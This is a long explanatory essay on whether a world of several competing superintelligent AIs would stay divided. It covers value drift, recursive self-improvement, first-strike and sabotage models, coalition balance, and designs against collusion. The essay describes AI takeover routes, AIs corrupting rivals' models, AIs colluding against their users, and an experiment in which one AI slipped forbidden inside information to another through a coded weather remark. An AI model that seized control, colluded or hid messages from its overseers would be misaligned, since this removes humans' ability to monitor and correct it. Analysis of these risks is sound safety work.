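# Competing superintelligent AIs: whether a divided future would be stable, how AI values could drift, and where humans would stand

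## What the question is and the terms it needs

A multipolar future is one in which several powers of comparable strength persist and none can overrule the rest. The term comes from international relations, where a "pole" is a state strong enough that the others must reckon with it. Writers on artificial intelligence use it for a world with more than one superintelligence, meaning an AI system that outperforms humans at practically every intellectual task. They ask whether power in such a world would stay divided over a long time, whether the AIs would keep pursuing their original goals, and how the humans living among them would fare.

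One example of a divided future has four such systems, each from a different company or government. Each runs as perhaps a million copies at once. On a given day, some copies of the first system design chips, others negotiate with the second system over electricity, and a few thousand develop a more capable system to replace the first. No system can command the other three, and each expects that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. At first they compete for data centres, power stations and factories. Later they compete for sunlight and metal elsewhere in the solar system, and after that for other stars, where a probe ten light-years away would receive a reply twenty years after sending a message home.

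In that scenario, one of the four might pull ahead of the others. The replacement might pursue slightly different goals from its designer's, and so might the probe after a few centuries of making its own decisions. Humans might not own any of the factories.

### The terms

Four households that share a private road, with no council or court to appeal to, are a small example of a multipolar world. Each can make life hard for the others, but none can give them orders. Scholars of international relations usually reserve "multipolar" for three or more powers and call a world of two "bipolar", while AI writers tend to use "multipolar" for any number above one. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short entry by Raemon and Dakara on a discussion site for alignment researchers, uses the term for any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. That is looser than the definition above, since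 it would also cover a world with one overwhelmingly strong AI that never tried to take over.

The opposite case is a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that stays almost invisible and enforces only a few background rules. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

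Bostrom counts even a moral code as a singleton, provided that nearly everyone follows it, that enforcement works, and that the code is detailed enough to coordinate the world's behaviour. By his definition, four AIs would form a singleton if they were under a treaty that none of them could break and that settled every important matter between them. Conversely, one AI whose distant copies had stopped answering to one another would no longer be one power. Whether a world is multipolar therefore depends on whether an agent or agreement at the top can reliably stop a challenge, not on the number of machines.

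A sub-agent is a copy or part of an AI that acts on its own for a time on behalf of the whole system, much as a sales representative abroad signs contracts without calling head office. The probe in the example is a sub-agent that can communicate with the rest of the system only very slowly.

A lineage is an AI together with its copies, its sub-agents and the successors it builds or helps to build. It is similar to a family firm, which includes the founder, the branch managers and the people later generations appoint. We need the term because a system that redesigns itself every few months will not last a thousand years in any ordinary sense, though its lineage might.

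Value drift is change in what an agent or lineage aims at that its earlier self did not choose and would not endorse. Suppose a charity opens to house homeless people. It promotes the staff who raise the most money, those staff hire others like themselves, and after thirty years the charity mostly raises money, which its founders never chose. Now suppose a woman gives up meat after weighing an argument that her younger self would have respected. Her values have changed, but they have not drifted. The distinction can be hard to draw, because an earlier self might endorse a change only after hearing the persuasion that caused it.

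### Three meanings of "stable"

In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), the political scientists Karl Deutsch and Singer defined stability as the probability that a system of states keeps its essential features, with no state dominant, most members surviving and no large-scale war. This definition, which still shapes the discussion, combines divided power with peace. It leaves out the persistence of values, which is reasonable because people studying states in 1964 had no reason to ask whether a state would design its own replacement. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be "perpetually stable", meaning that no internal challenger could ever emerge, which is close to the opposite of what Deutsch and Singer meant.

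A claim that a multipolar future is stable could mean that power stays divided, that peace holds, or that values persist. Any one of these can easily hold while another fails. Rome and Sasanian Persia fought repeatedly over about four centuries, but neither absorbed the other, so power stayed divided without lasting peace. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war with each other, and their peace outlasted the division of power, which ended when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Two AIs might fight for a thousand years over exactly the aims they began with, so that their values persisted without peace. Or they might keep both the balance of power and the peace while each, through a long chain of successors, came to pursue something that neither original system would have wanted.

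A world's values can change even if no lineage in it drifts, through selection among lineages. Suppose that two lineages start out equal and keep their aims perfectly, but one grows at 2 per cent a year and the other at 3 per cent. The faster one holds about 73 per cent of the total after a century and over 99 per cent after five centuries. The world as a whole then works almost entirely towards the faster lineage's aims, and a remedy for drift within lineages would not prevent this.

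A claim of stability also has to include a length of time, and the periods in this debate are extremely long. If an arrangement has a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down each year, the odds of its lasting a thousand years are about 37 per cent, and the odds of its lasting ten thousand are about one in 22,000. Such an arrangement would be very safe by the standards of human diplomacy, but it is nearly certain to fail on a cosmic timescale. If the yearly chance instead starts at one in a thousand and halves every century, the odds of the arrangement lasting for ever are roughly 82 per cent. Anyone who holds that a division of power, a singleton or a set of values could last indefinitely therefore has to hold that the risk of breakdown would keep falling fast enough, since a low but constant risk would eventually end it.

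### Where the question came from

The economist Robin Hanson extended the subject from states to the far future in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which models how selection among interstellar colonists eventually determines the behaviour of those at the frontier. His argument does not require the colonists to be AIs. In another essay, *The Great Filter*, Hanson cites a 1990 paper by Hansson and Stuart for an earlier form of this idea, the suggestion that competition among colonists should favour the fastest feasible growth because those who travel too slowly or choose not to replicate end up outnumbered.

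Bostrom raised the same worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), arguing that competition among future minds could select against much of what humans care about. His note on the singleton, based on informal remarks from 2002 and published in a journal in 2006, is partly an answer to it. He lists arms races, Hanson's colonisation race and evolutionary paths with terrible outcomes among the problems that a single top-level authority could solve. He also acknowledges that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, with no neighbour left to intervene, take in emigrants or serve as a better model. Divided power keeps a safeguard against one bad ruler but gives up the easiest cure for destructive competition, and this trade-off has been central to the debate ever since.

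The 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which introduced many readers to these ideas, says far more about a single AI taking over than about several AIs coexisting. Chapter 11 covers the second case, which it calls multipolar, and much of its concern is economic. In that scenario, cheap machine substitutes push human wages down towards the cost of running a machine, and the owners of capital collect the income. Digital populations can reproduce as fast as software can be copied, so they may grow until resources run short.

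Since 2025, a series of workshops has examined what its organisers call post-AGI equilibria. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work; an equilibrium is a state that nobody has reason to leave.) The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes the first, held on 14 July 2025. There, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether cooperative strategies can survive against agents that maximise replication and resource consumption. Morgan MacInnes, presenting joint work with Allan Dafoe, argued that technological competition sometimes pushes states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a game-theoretic argument that citizens' welfare can survive under some conditions, such as when only two states compete. The exchange suggests that conclusions about two competing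 powers may not hold when there are more.

Duvenaud, the computer scientist who convened the meeting with colleagues, thought afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible course of events in which human interests are respected after AGI. He wished that he and his colleagues had pushed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. The organisers planned a second workshop for December 2025 and invited applications for a third, in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. They asked in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* what good stable states people might hope to reach, and whether any equilibrium preserves human values that do not help their holders compete. The advertised talks included Paul Christiano's "A typical, reasonably-good future" and Sean Lavelle's "AGI and Military Strategic Instability".

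### Why the question is live

Since early 2024, no AI model has stayed ahead of its rivals for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2026 it counted how long each leading model had held the top score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it, and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times. The median lead in that period lasted about seven weeks and the longest 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the jumps from one leader to the next have also become smaller.

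These figures overstate how often power changes hands. Epoch counts changes in the leading model, even when both models belong to the same company. Five of the six longest leads belonged to OpenAI, and by Epoch's dates three of those ended when OpenAI released another model: o1-mini gave way to o1, o3-pro to GPT-5, and GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro. Epoch also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch's later table, after a routine recalculation, has GPT-5.5 Pro in front by 161.29 to 161.00, but the margins of error overlap almost entirely, so it would be fairer to call the two models level.

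A separate comparison by Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The lead therefore changes hands every few weeks if we compare models, less often if we compare companies, and not at all if we compare countries. The right unit depends on who would control a superintelligence, which is disputed. The record suggests that several developers are close enough together that more than one might reach superintelligence at nearly the same time. It is weak evidence about what would follow, because none of these models could use a seven-week lead to disable its competitors.

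There are three competing views of what would follow. The first is that some AI or alliance would eventually get far enough ahead to take control, so the multipolar period would be short. The second is that several powers would hold one another in check indefinitely, because each would lose too much by attacking and would gain from bargains. The third and bleakest is that power may stay divided but the contest itself would do the damage, because lineages that devote any resources to aims other than growth would fall behind those that do not. The views differ on four points: whether rival AIs could make agreements that hold, whether distance in space protects what each power has, whether an AI's values survive in its successors and copies, and whether humans would be safe among such powers.

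## The case that one power ends up in control

On this view, divided power does not last, because AI can do the work of improving AI. A developer with a slight lead uses its system to build a better one, which is in turn better at building the next. The lead widens with each round until the leader can stop everyone else from catching up. I. J. Good described the first part of this argument in 1965, writing that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" for this process.

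In his early account, Yudkowsky thought a round of improvement might take hours or less, since a machine could think at close to the clock speed of its processor. A rival one month behind would then be hundreds of rounds behind, so even a close race would leave the leader far ahead.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take complete control of the world. The holder would have a reason to use it whatever its goals were. Even a system that wanted only to cure diseases could expect a rival, if left alone, to compete for the same laboratories and perhaps attack one day. The argument therefore applies even if the leader isn't hostile, but only if its lead is large or growing and it can turn skill at AI research into power over other people and machines before rivals can protect themselves.

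### What a head start is worth

Whether a lead grows depends on how strongly improvement feeds back into further improvement. Cunningham and colleagues measure this with an elasticity, E, which is the percentage rise in the rate of new improvements when the existing level of technology rises by 1 per cent and outside inputs, such as human researchers, stay fixed. If E is below 1, technology's percentage growth rate falls over time. If E is 1, growth is exponential. If E is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising without any extra inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

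Suppose two developers follow the same path, but one starts earlier by a time L. If E is 1 and capability doubles every D, the leader stays 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower for as long as both continue. A three-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable if doubling takes a year, and 8 times as capable if it takes a month.

If E is 2, capability grows in proportion to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is the date when the formula would reach infinity. The follower's T is later by L, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 1 + L/(T − t), which grows without limit as t approaches T. If E is one half, capability grows with the square of the time spent. When the follower has been running for a time s, the leader is ahead by a factor of (1 + L/s)², which falls towards 1 as s increases.

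| Feedback | The leader's multiple over a rival three months behind |
|---|---|
| E = ½ | 4 when the rival has run for three months, 1.56 after a year, 1.10 after five years |
| E = 1, doubling every month | 8 throughout |
| E = 2 | 1.25 a year before T, 2 three months before, 14 one week before |

Growth of the last kind would stop at some limit set by chips, energy or physics, and a follower that kept going would reach the same limit three months later. So even a lead from explosive growth is temporary unless the leader uses it to stay ahead.

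If growth is exponential, the leader can pull decisively ahead only if the doubling time is much shorter than its lead over the nearest rival. Recent AI development has been far from meeting this condition, since training a successor has commonly taken three to six months, while a top model typically leads for only about seven weeks. Changes to the software around a model need no retraining and could come much faster, though nobody knows how much improvement they could bring.

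### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the process's acceleration is already self-sustaining. They multiplied three quantities: how much algorithmic progress comes from a given growth in research effort, how much research effort a more capable model adds, and how much capability increases with better algorithms. A product above 1 means the acceleration sustains itself.

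They set the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the effort behind it have each roughly tripled every year. They set the last at 6.5, using the relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They found almost no direct evidence for the middle quantity, but they could work out how large it would have to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

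Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. Engineers at Anthropic, surveyed for the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that using Claude sped up their work fourfold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. A gain of a little over ninefold would have reached the threshold by the same calculation.

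This is less reassuring than it looks. The paper also lists an estimate by Anson Ho that the efficiency of the whole training process improves tenfold a year. If we use that instead of threefold and change nothing else, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which is below 9. But the growth rate of research inputs has probably risen too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The threshold could therefore be above or below 9 per cent. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, two of the paper's authors called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

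AI self-improvement might start to compound without any clear sign. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. When it is above 1, the effects of an improvement compound from one development cycle to the next. A system can pass that point before anyone notices a speed-up, and progress can be very rapid without passing it. A leader and its rivals might therefore both misjudge whether they were in a race where improvements compound.

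An acceleration could also be temporary. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot helping with the harvest, to model the common view that agents contribute to frontier research but pick only the low-hanging fruit. Suppose two steps in training a model each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any compute, training would still need half as much as before.

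Chips may be a harder limit. If new algorithms bring gains only at larger scale, as some evidence suggests, a developer with brilliant ideas but a fixed stock of chips would soon stop making progress. Local opposition has also made it harder to build the data centres that house chips, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey on whether the growth rate of effective compute, which combines hardware with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Both estimates predate most of the evidence above, which on balance supports higher ones.

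### From better algorithms to power over others

The gaps between today's developers would matter far more if AI research sped up. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, draws on an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that progress in AI software amounts to doubling effective compute about every six months. Automating the research might cut this to one or two months. Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, which equals a 2.2-fold difference in effective compute at the present rate but would equal a 128-fold difference if doubling took a month. The same change would raise the value of a seven-week lead from a factor of 1.2 to about 3. Faster research might therefore decide the contest between countries but leave the leading American companies within reach of one another.

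But software 128 times as efficient does not make its owner 128 times as powerful. Cunningham and colleagues expect any early acceleration to be strongest in work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and they warn that it may not carry over to messier work. Taking control of the world would involve a lot of messier work, such as building factories, which takes time, and gaining political influence, which usually takes years. However, Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a small gap in technical skill could become a large gap in power if capabilities rose quickly.

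Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a leading country that never attacks anyone. If growth becomes faster than exponential, a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one, and with no trade or copying between countries the largest would eventually produce almost everything. But the United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To prevent this, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is plausible for whichever country leads in AI, since a rise in output share on the scale of Britain's during the industrial revolution would take the American share to about 70 per cent.

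Copying is a more serious obstacle. Followers can take apart a leader's robots or train their own models on the outputs of the leader's models, rather than make the discoveries themselves. Even a graph in OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems easier to reproduce. American companies would also want to sell their AI's services abroad, where most of the world's factories are, and much of the new machinery would end up there. To outgrow everyone else, a government would have to block sales that made its own country richer. Forethought concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the others, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort. It suggests this might happen through an alliance that extends existing controls on chip exports, or through a small group that seizes power in a coup.

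One participant in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought that leaks would matter less once AI did the research, because no human would know the important secrets. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the others unless they attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This is a good answer to spying, but it doesn't deal with trade. Customers would learn something from any AI work the country sold, but refusing to sell would mean giving up income and the use of foreign factories.

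A single company would have a harder time. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that somehow acquired $1 trillion of it would need nine doublings to overtake everyone else combined. That would take nine months if its factories and robots doubled every month, but nine years if they doubled every year, as Forethought originally expected soon after AGI. Few companies could hold off governments and competitors for nine years, but Forethought has since said that fast enough doubling looks more plausible than it first thought.

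In Sytsma's model, one side can also win more slowly, through what he calls a decisive economic advantage. The model tracks the gaps between two economies in technology, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. In one illustrative run, the leader starts six months ahead, with a technology gap that would shrink if nothing else supported it. The leader still pulls away over 20 years, because widespread use generates experience that improves the technology and income that pays for more hardware. When these links are weak and hardware is scarce, the follower catches up. In this model, an intelligence explosion would be sufficient for dominance but not necessary.

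These runs are much better evidence of what could happen than of what is likely. Sytsma had no historical data for the strength of the links between use and improvement, so he tried a range from no link to a very strong one. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that its owners stay in control of it. Even at the strongest setting for self-improving technology, a twofold lead would take about 17 months to become fourfold if nothing else widened it. That is slow enough for rivals to respond, and far slower than the hours Yudkowsky described.

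### Striking before a rival can defend itself

A leader might attack its rivals before outgrowing them, by breaking into the computers on which they train their systems and deleting or quietly corrupting the models. In a simple model of the timing, the leader needs A days to prepare an attack, the rival needs B days to build a defence, and the rival reaches the relevant level of ability G days after the leader. The attack succeeds if A is less than G + B. The time each system took to reach that level doesn't affect the result, so long as it was the same for both.

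If the gap is 49 days and a defence takes ten, any attack the leader has ready within 59 days succeeds. Because of the gap, a rival that can defend itself exactly as fast as the leader can attack will still lose. A follower that wanted to strike first would be in a much worse position, because its attack time plus the gap (A + G) would have to be less than the leader's defence time (B).

A leader able to attack might still decide against it. Suppose it values total victory at 100, living alongside its rival at 60, and a failed attack at 40. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is better than one in three. If retaliation would reduce the value of failure to zero, the chance has to be better than 60 per cent. Anything that makes failure worse, such as losing a valuable trading partner, makes an attack less attractive.

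More competitors make it harder for the leader to take control. With four systems, the leader has to disable three. If it has an 80 per cent chance against each, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating all of them is only 51 per cent. It may not know that it is the leader, since a rival could secretly be further ahead. An AI in that position has a strong reason to secure its own defence first, because being attacked without one would be the worst outcome.

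The model leaves out a lot, including bargaining and the constant repair that real defences need. It treats the contest as a single encounter in which a finished defence works forever. In cyberattacks, the attacker has the advantage when neither side has searched very hard for flaws, since it needs to find only one that the defender missed. A defender that could find and fix nearly all of them would have the advantage instead, and a superintelligent defender might manage that. So the case that a first strike would succeed is strongest when the attacker is far ahead of only one or two rivals whose defences are unfinished.

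### Whether rivals would sabotage the leader first

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states that were behind would try to stop a competitor from reaching superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the proposal in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. The largest training runs need enormous, conspicuous data centres. A rival could slow such a project with covert sabotage or a cyberattack and, if that failed, could bomb the data centres. Because any one rival could do this, nobody would gain by racing for a monopoly.

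Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a crude version of this deterrence already exists. They want governments to make it more stable by building data centres away from cities, agreeing on which projects count as threatening, and using AI to help with inspections. They aim to delay superintelligence until the world is ready for it. Even if the plan fully succeeded, it would not settle what happens among superintelligences afterwards.

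Mowshowitz thinks the idea is worth preparing for but doubts that it describes the current world. Deterrence works only if every major power believes that the others take superintelligence seriously and would act to stop it, and that their action would either succeed or lead to total war. States have often failed to act on much clearer threats. North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. It would be harder to recognise that superintelligence was close than to detect a bomb test, and a government that did recognise it might prefer to ignore it.

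He also questions whether sabotage would achieve much. Developers keep backups, and spies will have fewer opportunities as AI takes over more of the work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that a well-funded effort would delay a project by at least some months, but Mowshowitz is not sure how much a few months would help. In a close race they could help a great deal, since a seven-month delay would erase a seven-month lead. The saboteur may have to do it again, though, because destroying chips does not destroy what the leader has learned.

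Timing is the larger difficulty. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower's intervention works much better while the gap is small, and an established intelligence explosion generally resists intervention. Yet the feedback driving the explosion might cross its threshold before anyone can see progress accelerate. A government may act too late if it waits for proof, but acting early means risking a war on weak evidence. Sabotage therefore makes a quick victory less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it gives the leader a reason to hide its work.

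### How a divided world could still become a singleton

One power could still take control even if none did in the first few years. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* allows for a singleton that forms after a multipolar beginning, for instance because a later technology gives one power a new lead. The powers might also merge by agreement. The main reason to expect a balance instead is that weaker powers could combine against a leader, but they would have to do so each time a new lead appeared.

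Expansion into space could provide such a lead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected most of the rest could build an economy far larger than any on Earth. Forethought points out that a country might briefly produce 90 per cent of world output through better technology, then lose that position as others caught up. If it claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources in the meantime, its lead would become permanent. It is less clear whether a power with 60 per cent of output could take much more than 60 per cent of those resources, because that would depend on how far the first to arrive could exclude the others. A power that could stop its rivals from launching anything could claim the resources without defeating them on Earth.

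If Bostrom is right that a singleton could prevent any later challenge, a single success would be permanent, so a divided world would last only if no power took control at any of these openings.

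## The case that many powers can hold each other in balance

A leader can be stronger than any single rival and still be weaker than all of them together. The AI researcher Beren Millidge bases the case for a lasting balance on this point in a January 2026 essay. He compares the situation to strategy games such as *Civilization*, where land brings people, science and soldiers, and soldiers win more land. Someone playing against the computer usually gets so far ahead that the outcome is no longer in doubt, but when several people play one another, the others see the leader's advantage growing and join forces to stop it.

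### A leader against everyone else

Suppose three AIs, A, B and C, hold 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the world's power, and allies can add their strength together. A would have the advantage over B or C alone, by 40 to 30, but would lose to the pair by 60 to 40. B and C could lose up to a third of their joint strength to poor coordination and still match A. If A had 60 per cent, it could beat any alliance, so the others can balance the leader only while it has less than half the total.

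The alliance also has to form in time. If A grows at 3 per cent a year and the others at 2 per cent, A needs about 42 years to match B and C combined. If A doubles its strength every month while the others take two months, it needs about five weeks. Millidge accepts that extremely fast growth would defeat a coalition. He leans towards thinking it won't happen, partly because returns in AI seem to diminish, since developers have to double the resources they put into training each time they want to cut a model's errors by the same amount again. If growth tails off, the leader's advantage stops growing, and the remaining AIs can form alliances of roughly equal strength.

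A can counter by offering B a share of what C owns. If they split C's 30 equally, A ends up with 55 and B with 45, and B then faces a stronger neighbour with no ally left. B should therefore hold out for 20 of the 30, which would leave both with 50. But B would also end up with 50 if it joined C and they divided A's 40 equally. Ignoring the costs of war, B has no reason to prefer one alliance to the other. Coalitions can therefore keep any single power from winning, but in either case one of the three powers disappears.

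Millidge's own account of multiplayer games ends similarly. Some players drop out early, and the shifting alliances usually settle into two blocs, almost perfectly matched and permanently at war. Such a world would keep power divided, but it would not be stable by Deutsch and Singer's definition. Millidge thinks AIs might do better, because they can want things other than relative power. They could agree to share the universe in proportion to their strength on Earth, if they could find a way to make the agreement hold.

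He thinks coalitions form more readily in games than they have in history, because players can talk instantly and mostly play to win. For most of history, he thinks, revolts and internal disorder limited empires more than their neighbours did. Coalitions became the main check only around the 17th and 18th centuries, when European states could hold large territories without constant rebellion. AIs could communicate at least as easily as players do, so games may be a better comparison for them than history. But games are a poor comparison in another respect, because a *Civilization* player can't become ten times more intelligent halfway through, as an AI might.

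### How success invites specialists

Coalitions need members with some foresight. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a 2025 talk, Millidge describes how frequency-dependent selection can produce a similar balance without foresight. In this kind of selection, how well a type does depends on how common it is. As a type spreads, others gain more by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks.

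In a simple example, a specialist gains 3 units of food whenever it meets the common type and loses 1 unit whenever it meets anything else. If the common type makes up a share p of the population, the specialist's average gain per meeting is 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1. At a share of 60 per cent the gain is 1.4 units, so specialists multiply and the common type declines. At 25 per cent the gain is zero and specialising no longer helps. Millidge describes this as the limiting case of coalition politics, with very many players who push back against whoever is winning without having to meet one another.

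His main example is plankton. Ocean water is much the same everywhere, and the plankton in it compete hard for the same light, yet no super-plankton has displaced the rest. He gives three reasons. Returns diminish, so being twice as good at something rarely brings twice the benefit. Energy is limited, so an organism that puts more energy into armour has less for growth. And every species creates opportunities for others, such as those that eat it.

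The plankton example shows that harsh competition does not have to end in a single winner. It is less encouraging for the competitors themselves, since an ecosystem can keep its variety while most of its members are eaten. A leading AI might also be able to study a specialist that preys on it and copy the specialist's methods, which a plankton species cannot do. An organism needs resources to maintain every extra ability, whereas an AI might need little more than storage to keep an unused skill. A leader that could be good at everything with so few extra resources would leave few openings for specialists.

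### When competitors cooperate

Millidge goes further and argues that competition can produce decent behaviour. A group whose members help one another can beat individuals who fight alone, and he thinks affection, honesty and anger at cheats evolved in humans largely for this reason. A society of AIs might develop similar habits independently, as very different animals have.

He expects this only under certain conditions. The agents need roughly equal power, because a dictator has no reason to compromise. Most dealings must offer gains to both sides. Agents must remember past dealings, have reputations to lose, and communicate well enough to negotiate. Their computing power must also be limited. A rule such as "do not steal" is a shortcut for calculating who might retaliate, and people follow the rule because they cannot redo the calculation every time.

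A simple repeated game illustrates the value of memory. Suppose two AIs earn 3 each whenever they cooperate. One that cheats earns 5 once, but then trust is gone and both earn 1 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always q, cooperation earns 3/(1 − q) on average and cheating earns 5 + q/(1 − q), so cooperation pays better when q is above one half. But if cheating means destroying the partner, there are no later rounds with that partner, q falls to zero, and cheating pays better. Good behaviour between two AIs may therefore depend on a third that would punish an attack.

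AIs could meet some of these conditions better than humans do. They could share their internal states directly instead of describing them in words, and they would not forget a betrayal after 60 years. They might also be able to inspect one another's code, which would make deception much harder. Other conditions look harder for them to meet. An AI that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staplers have less to trade than two people with many different wants. And an AI with enough computing power could work out the best time to betray each partner. It might always conclude that the time had not yet come, and so cooperate forever, but none of its values would rule out betrayal.

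### Checks, balances and many small services

The Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, by Mark S. Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann (updated in 2024), makes an institutional version of the case that starts from voluntary exchange. In the chapter *Welcome New Players*, they argue that an AI that is small compared with the rest of the world gets most of what it wants from others, so it has an interest in keeping up the rules that let them trade. For example, an AI with 1 per cent of the world's resources depends on the other 99 per cent. This interest weakens as an AI grows, and they warn that the shared expectation of voluntary dealing could collapse if one AI became so large that the rest of the world was not much bigger.

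They take the United States Constitution as their model, because it gives officials limited powers and sets institutions against one another. This makes government slower, but they think avoiding tyranny is worth it. They would apply the same approach to AIs by securing computers in ways that do not depend on how clever the attacker is, and by having physical defences monitor one another. They also want to make a takeover look impossible, because even a mistaken fear of one could provoke a first strike.

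Courts, voters and soldiers who already accept a constitution can uphold it, but rival superintelligences may have nothing equivalent. Rules that no AI could break would come close to being what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making power at the highest level. If a strong AI could break the rules, the others would have to form a coalition to enforce them. Shared rules would still help, because the others could act together more easily if they already agreed on what counts as an offence.

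The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that anyone needs to build independent superintelligent agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed organising advanced AI as a collection of services. A later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, describes how this could work for a large project. Some AI models compete to propose plans, others compete to find faults in those plans, and people use this advice to choose a plan. Specialised agents carry it out in limited steps, while separate systems check budgets and progress and report to people.

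The familiar objection is that the AIs would secretly work together against their users. Drexler replies that designers can control most of the conditions that collusion depends on.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| only a few systems need to take part | many systems need to take part |
| it works even if some refuse | a single refusal ruins it |
| the systems have similar histories and aims | their histories differ and their aims conflict |
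| any two systems can communicate | information passes only through a few chosen channels |
| they interact repeatedly and see what others do | each makes one decision and sees little |
| all of them know these facts | they lack this knowledge |

If ten critics each have an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing a false answer, the answer gets past all of them only about 11 per cent of the time. If the critics are ten copies of one model that always make the same choice, it gets through 80 per cent of the time. Variety among critics therefore matters at least as much as their number. Secret communication between systems may also be hard to prevent. *Welcome New Players* describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad inside news about Microsoft and was not allowed to disclose it, but could talk about the weather. When someone asked it about investing in the company,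 it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI understood the hint.

Drexler's conditions are in tension with Millidge's. Open communication and repeated dealings make it easier for AIs to deceive their users together, but also to unite against an AI that is trying to take over. A designer who prevented collusion might therefore also prevent the coalition on which the balance depends. The two proposals fit different situations. Drexler's suits an organisation that controls all of its systems and can decide what each one sees, but once several superintelligences control their own computers, nobody can keep them isolated from one another.

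### Whether competition breeds sameness

Both men rely on variety, and whether competition preserves it is partly an empirical question. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Digital Red Queen*, using Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write small programs called warriors, which share one computer's memory. The last warrior running wins, and a warrior can stop a rival by, for example, placing a fatal instruction where the rival will execute it.

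The researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write the warriors and suggest changes to them. They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 written by humans. As a group, these specialists beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of the human warriors, but on average a single specialist beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent. Frequency-dependent selection requires the pattern they found, in which it was fairly easy to produce a warrior that could beat a known opponent but that warrior was usually weak against others.

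They then ran 96 separate arms races, each from a different starting warrior. In every round, the model had to produce a warrior that could beat the winners of earlier rounds. The researchers tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors they had not met, and later winners did steadily better. Warriors from different arms races also became more alike in which opponents they did well or badly against, although their code stayed as varied as before.

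The pull towards similar behaviour was weak. It did not appear in every run, and the fitted trend implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Another result gives more reason to doubt that rivals would stay different. Variety can last when strategies form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, because none of them is best. When warriors trained against up to ten past winners instead of only the latest, the number of such cycles fell by 77 per cent. Superintelligences would presumably keep good records of past rivals, so the long memory that supports reputations might also remove one cause of variety.

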